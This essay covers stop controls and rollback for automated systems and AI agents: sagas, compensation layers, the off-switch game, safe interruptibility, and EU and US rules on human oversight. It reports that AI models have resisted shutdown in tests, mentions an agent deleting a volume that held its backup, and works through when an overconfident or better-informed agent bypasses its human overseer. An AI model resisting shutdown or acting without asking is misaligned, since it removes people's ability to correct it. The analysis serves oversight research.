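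The system should also keep a log of who received which warning, when, and whether that person could have stopped the process. The log should include the stops that people considered and rejected, with their reasons, because a later inquiry would otherwise have to rely on memories, which change once people know the outcome. For AI agents, the program that runs the model has to keep the log, since a model's own explanation of what it did is weak evidence.

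Logs can make people more cautious in unhelpful ways. An officer who expects a hostile inquiry may avoid putting doubts in writing. Even a complete record does little good if the institution that holds it won't publish it, as was the case with the Minab inquiry in late October.

### Releasing in stages

Software companies can limit the damage from a bad change by giving it to a few users first. A company with a million users might release a new version to 1 percent of them, watch for errors for a day, and then move to 10 percent, 50 percent and everyone. A fault that engineers notice at the first stage affects at most 10,000 people. Engineers can stop the release by sending those users back to the old version, which is still running.

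Rare faults are unlikely to show up in a small stage, however. A fault that affects one user in 50,000 has only about an 18 percent chance of appearing among the first 10,000. Releasing in stages also delays security fixes for most users. Running two versions side by side can cause trouble, as Knight Capital found when its eighth server kept the old program. Going back is also difficult once the new version has saved data that the old one cannot read.

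### Sagas and compensating actions

An ordinary database transaction locks the records it needs, makes its changes, and discards them all if one fails, so nobody else sees a half-finished result. But a transaction that takes hours would keep other users waiting that long. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that was done.

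Booking a trip is the usual example. Each step has a partner that makes up for it.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a $300 flight | Cancel the flight | A $40 fee |
| 2 | Reserve a hotel room | Cancel the room | Nothing |
| 3 | Rent a car | Cancel the car | Nothing |

Suppose the first two steps succeed but the rental firm has no cars. The program then works backwards, cancelling the room and then the flight. The traveler has lost $40, and the airline may have refused the seat to another customer in the meantime. So compensation repairs the situation but doesn't erase what happened. The traveler may also lose patience and try again, which could book everything twice. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* describes this danger. Programmers guard against it by giving each request a number, so that a repeated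 request has no further effect.

The order of the steps matters as much as the compensations. If the airline gives no refunds and the car is unavailable one time in ten, booking the flight first loses $30 on average. Booking it last avoids this loss, because by then the room and the car are confirmed and can still be cancelled for free. In almost any process, engineers can put the reversible steps first and the hold point just before the step that cannot be compensated.

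### Undo for AI agents

A trip has three known steps, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list every compensation in advance. Few researchers have tackled this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and run for long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, about 6 percent. Most of the difficulty is in undoing effects outside the agent. A program can restore an agent's own notes from a saved copy, but reversing a payment depends on somebody else's computer. The survey found that rollback of outside effects was the rarest kind.

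A program can wait until an error occurs before looking for a way to undo its actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that logs each call before carrying it out, then marks it as completed or failed. When something goes wrong, the layer looks up the compensation for each logged call, meaning the action that undoes it, and runs it with details from the log. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous because if a programmer forgot to pair a deletion tool with one that restores what was deleted, the rollback would silently skip the deletion. Treating every unpaired tool as irreversible would be safer but would cause more interruptions.

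Preparing the undo before the action is more reliable. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it, so each tool in its system has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second does the work, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies its structure and contents to a temporary folder. This protection ends once the agent's session is final, because the program then empties the folder.

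The copy takes up space, and saving a one-terabyte database at 200 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes, so an impatient engineer would be tempted to skip it. *CoAgent* cannot reverse payments or outgoing email. It labels them unrecoverable and holds them until every agent ahead in the queue has finished, so that no earlier agent can still change the facts a payment depends on.

*POLAR* (2026) instead searches for an undo path before a tool runs. The tested wrapper checks the proposed path against the system's present state but does not simulate the complete state after the action, so it could accept a path that the action itself would destroy. Before Crane's agent deleted the storage volume, restoring from the backup would have looked like a workable way to undo the deletion, but the backup was inside the volume. *POLAR* also describes STRATUS, a system in which a separate undo agent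 keeps a list of recent actions and reverses them if the problem's severity score gets worse.

Rollback is harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent enters a wrong price and a second sends 500 invoices based on it. Correcting the price leaves 500 wrong invoices, so the second agent's work needs compensation too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. It sorts actions into those a program can compensate fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last kind. It acknowledges that the gap between its specification and the software companies now run is widest for rollback.

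### Why a machine might let itself be switched off

These methods assume that the system does not work against the person trying to stop it, but some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests. The theoretical worry predates those tests. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine with a goal usually cannot reach it while switched off, so it might resist shutdown even without any wish to survive.

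In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch enabled. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it without consulting a person, propose it and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her. She knows how good it would be, and she lets the robot proceed only if it would help.

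Suppose an agent could delete some old files. It estimates a 70 percent chance that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them is worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that somebody does, in which case deleting them is worth −20.

| Agent's choice | Nobody needs the files | Somebody needs them | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
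| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next best choice, because the person prevents the bad deletions and allows the good ones. Her decision gives the agent information, and information that it can use without giving anything up never lowers the expected value of a choice. If the agent were certain that nobody needed the files, deleting and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

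Researchers had earlier tried to make a machine indifferent to its off switch. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) found that at best this leaves the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty gives the machine a positive reason to wait, which is a stronger result but depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the person chooses well. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than deleting at once if she errs less than about 46 percent of the time. Suppose the agent overestimates its own judgment and puts the chance that nobody needs the files at 99 percent. It then calculates that deleting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it bypasses anyone who errs more than about 2 percent of the time. The overconfident agent therefore bypasses people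 who err between about 2 and 46 percent of the time, even though waiting for them would be better on average.

It also matters whether the person wrongly approves bad actions or wrongly refuses good ones. Professional testers stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic inserted into their sessions. If the person in the example did equally badly but approved every good deletion, waiting would be worth about 1.8, still more than the 1 from deleting at once. In the game, careless approval removes most of the benefit of asking, but only refusing good actions can make asking worse than acting. The game leaves out any loss from waiting, though, and if the delay lost more than 0.8, the agent would do better to delete at once.

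Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They also described a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what to do and the child is a poor judge of driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

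A sensible person may also lack facts that the agent has. Suppose the agent has read a log proving that the files are duplicates, while the person thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. On her information, deleting them is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she refuses. The agent expects 0 if it asks and 10 if it deletes them without asking, so it does better by not asking, even though neither of them has made an error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies games in which the person and the agent have different information. Here the agent could show her the log, but an agent that has read a million lines cannot show her all of them.

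An agent with another source of information might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. The original game excludes this because the robot can learn only from the person's answer. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose.

The game also assumes that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. Nobody has shown that training gives today's language models that aim, or well-calibrated doubt about how to pursue it. The mathematics is best read as describing what to train for. Engineers can compare an agent's stated confidence with how often it is right.

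### Learning from an interruption

A machine that learns from experience can learn the wrong behavior from being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a worker halts the robot outside and carries it in, and it earns nothing for that trip. Going outside then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In a different setting, it might learn to avoid the worker.

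*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addresses this by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement for the robot's way of choosing actions, not as part of the task. Whether the robot learns the right lesson depends on the learning method. An on-policy method estimates an action's value from what followed when the robot took it, including on rainy days. An off-policy method uses what the best available actions would bring from that point on, so halfway through a trip it still values the robot's position at 10, the amount the robot could earn by continuing, even if the worker then carries the robot indoors.

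Off-policy methods can therefore learn the same behavior they would have learned if nobody had intervened, provided that interruptions are rare enough for the robot to complete some trips. This solves a narrower problem than the off-switch game addresses. It keeps past interruptions from distorting what a machine learns, but a machine that can plan ahead might still predict the next one and have an incentive to prevent it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two results as complementary.

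### What the rules require

The clearest legal duty to make AI systems stoppable is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

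Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it in July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Act exempts purely military systems, and most coding agents do not count as high-risk. Article 14 also sets no time limit for a stop to work, so a company could formally comply with a stop button that nobody would reach in time.

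American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive last revised in January 2023. Its main safeguard is that senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. A substantial change requires another review. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or request further instructions from the operator.

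Many people misunderstand the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in the department's policy. Some systems, such as cyber weapons, are exempt from the review. The directive governs weapons more than the software that finds targets for them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain, from targeting software to weapon, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

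The directive may soon change. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter that credited the 2023 version with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination," according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) that the government had published no new text by the end of the month. From these accounts, the 2023 version is still the latest public one. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the bill's path through Congress uncertain.

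International rules are further from being adopted. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

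An earlier draft included a hold point that would have required people to review an AI system's targets before an attack. On the last day of talks in September, American and Russian diplomats had it removed, along with requirements that such weapons behave predictably and reliably, according to 谭, citing the Washington Post. Governments can restore these provisions during the next two years, but they will need the agreement of the United States and Russia.

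### Half-finished processes, rivals and fear

Stopping halfway is sometimes more dangerous than finishing, as critics of stop controls point out. A surgeon cannot walk away in the middle of an operation, and a company that halts while moving accounts between two databases may end up with some accounts in both and some in neither. Designers can avoid much of this danger by dividing the work into batches and letting the system stop only between them. If a program splits a ten-minute move into 20 equal batches, someone who presses stop waits at most 30 seconds for the current batch to finish, and every account is then in one database. The time to halt in question 2 should include those 30 seconds.

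Some processes cannot be divided, so their last hold point has to come before the dangerous stretch begins. The claim that a half-finished process is worse than a finished one also deserves checking, since the people who make it often want the process to finish. In 1914, Russian generals warned Tsar Nicholas that a partial mobilization would cause confusion. The warning was partly sound, and they used it to get a general mobilization.

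A second complaint is that rivals who do not pause will gain an advantage. This is a real problem when seconds decide the outcome, as they do for a ship under missile attack. In most other cases the measures cause little delay at the critical moment, because staff can keep logs, replace old access keys, prepare a second plan and check fixed targets long before a crisis.

A system that its owners cannot stop may also help an adversary. Gallego warned that an adversary might provoke accidents by manipulating American weapons that the military had rushed into service. Still, a government that believes its rival has removed every pause for human approval will find it hard to keep its own. An agreement could help, but inspectors would struggle to verify it because a software update can remove an approval step overnight without changing how the weapon looks.

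A stop control that nobody dares to use can be worse than none, because managers will accept more risk if they believe someone can stop the process. Reprimands like the one Stanislav Petrov received discourage people from using such controls. An institution can start by promising not to punish people who stop a process in good faith. The promise is more convincing if the institution also covers the cost of mistaken stops, so that an hour's lost production does not reduce the operator's bonus or her department's budget.

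If nobody has pressed a stop button in a thousand shifts, nothing may have gone wrong, or everyone may have been afraid to press it. Managers can find out which by deliberately introducing harmless faults, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If a plant introduces 20 a year without warning and the staff stop the process for only five, its managers know that they cannot rely on the button. They can then switch to a process that halts unless someone tells it to continue.
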